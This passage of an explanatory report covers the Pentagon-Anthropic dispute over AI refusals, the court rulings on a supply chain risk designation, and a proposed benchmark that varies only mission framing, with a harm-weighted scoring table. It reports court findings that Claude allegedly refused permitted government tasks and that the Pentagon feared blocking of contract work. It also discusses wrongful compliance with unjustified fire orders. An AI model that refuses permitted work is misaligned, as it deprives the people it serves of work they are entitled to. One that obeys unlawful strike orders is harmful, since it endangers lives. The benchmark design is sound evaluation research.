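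The two sides also worried about different refusal errors, the Pentagon about false refusal and Amodei about wrongful compliance. Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Dnes.bg also quotes him as saying that constitutional protections depend on having people in the armed forces who would disobey illegal orders, which autonomous weapons wouldn't guarantee.

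After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California blocked one designation, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" and requires no hostile intent.

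The appeals court treated the model's refusals as part of the risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block work that the contract allowed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the court also cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. Whether those were false refusals depends on what the tasks were.

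Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court hadn't decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely.

On the same day, Michael said in a television interview that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war activities. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exclusions Amodei describes.

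The Pentagon has begun using versions of leading models adapted for military work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). These versions may refuse much less often than the public models tested in the two benchmarks. Those public models are also no longer their makers' newest.

### A test that varies only the mission

No published study appears to vary the mission while holding the wording constant. The two benchmarks don't compare missions at all, and they contain no orders that a model should refuse. A better test could work like this:

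1. Researchers write several hundred short scenarios that end in an order to fire. Military lawyers and officers agree beforehand that half of the orders are justified and half are not.
2. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in whether the order is called "defensive" or "offensive". The people at risk, the evidence and the time left stay the same, so the model's answer should too.
3. Other versions keep the label and change one fact, such as whether the target has people aboard or whether the attacker can return tomorrow. Where that fact changes whether the order is justified, the model's answer should change.
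4. The model operates a simulated weapon and can fire, refuse or ask a person. The researchers run each version several times, because a model may not give the same answer twice.

The researchers should test nuclear orders separately, because naming a nuclear weapon also changes how many people a mistake would kill. They could compare two nuclear orders that differ only in whether the enemy has already used nuclear weapons. They should also give the model harmless tasks containing the same words, such as translating the order into French. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the vocabulary.

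The score has to include both errors, wrongly firing and wrongly refusing, and the harm each does. Suppose three models each receive 100 justified and 100 unjustified orders to fire at a possible missile, and another 100 of each to strike a building. With the harm figures from the earlier worked cases, a mistaken shot at a missile track counts as 1 and a missed missile as 100, while a mistaken strike on a building counts as 42 and a wrongly refused strike as 2.

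| Model | Missile: wrongful compliance / false refusals | Building: wrongful compliance / false refusals | All false refusals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 | 4,300 |
| Same threshold for both | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 20 | 1,450 |
| Different thresholds | 30 / 2 | 2 / 30 | 32 | 374 |

The model with different thresholds does the least harm, even though it makes 64 mistakes and the model with a single threshold makes 40. A benchmark that counted only false refusals would rank the three models from most harmful to least harmful.

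If a model asks a person whether to fire, that should count as a third outcome, separate from firing and refusing, and be scored by the effects of the delay. But if the answer would come too late to stop a real attack, asking should count as a false refusal.

With 300 justified and 300 unjustified orders for each mission, the researchers could measure an error rate of about 10% to within three or four percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a model refuses strikes on buildings much more readily than shots at missiles. But to be 95% confident that a model obeys fewer than one in 1,000 unjustified nuclear launch orders, the researchers would have to invent about 3,000 such orders, and the model would have to refuse all of them.
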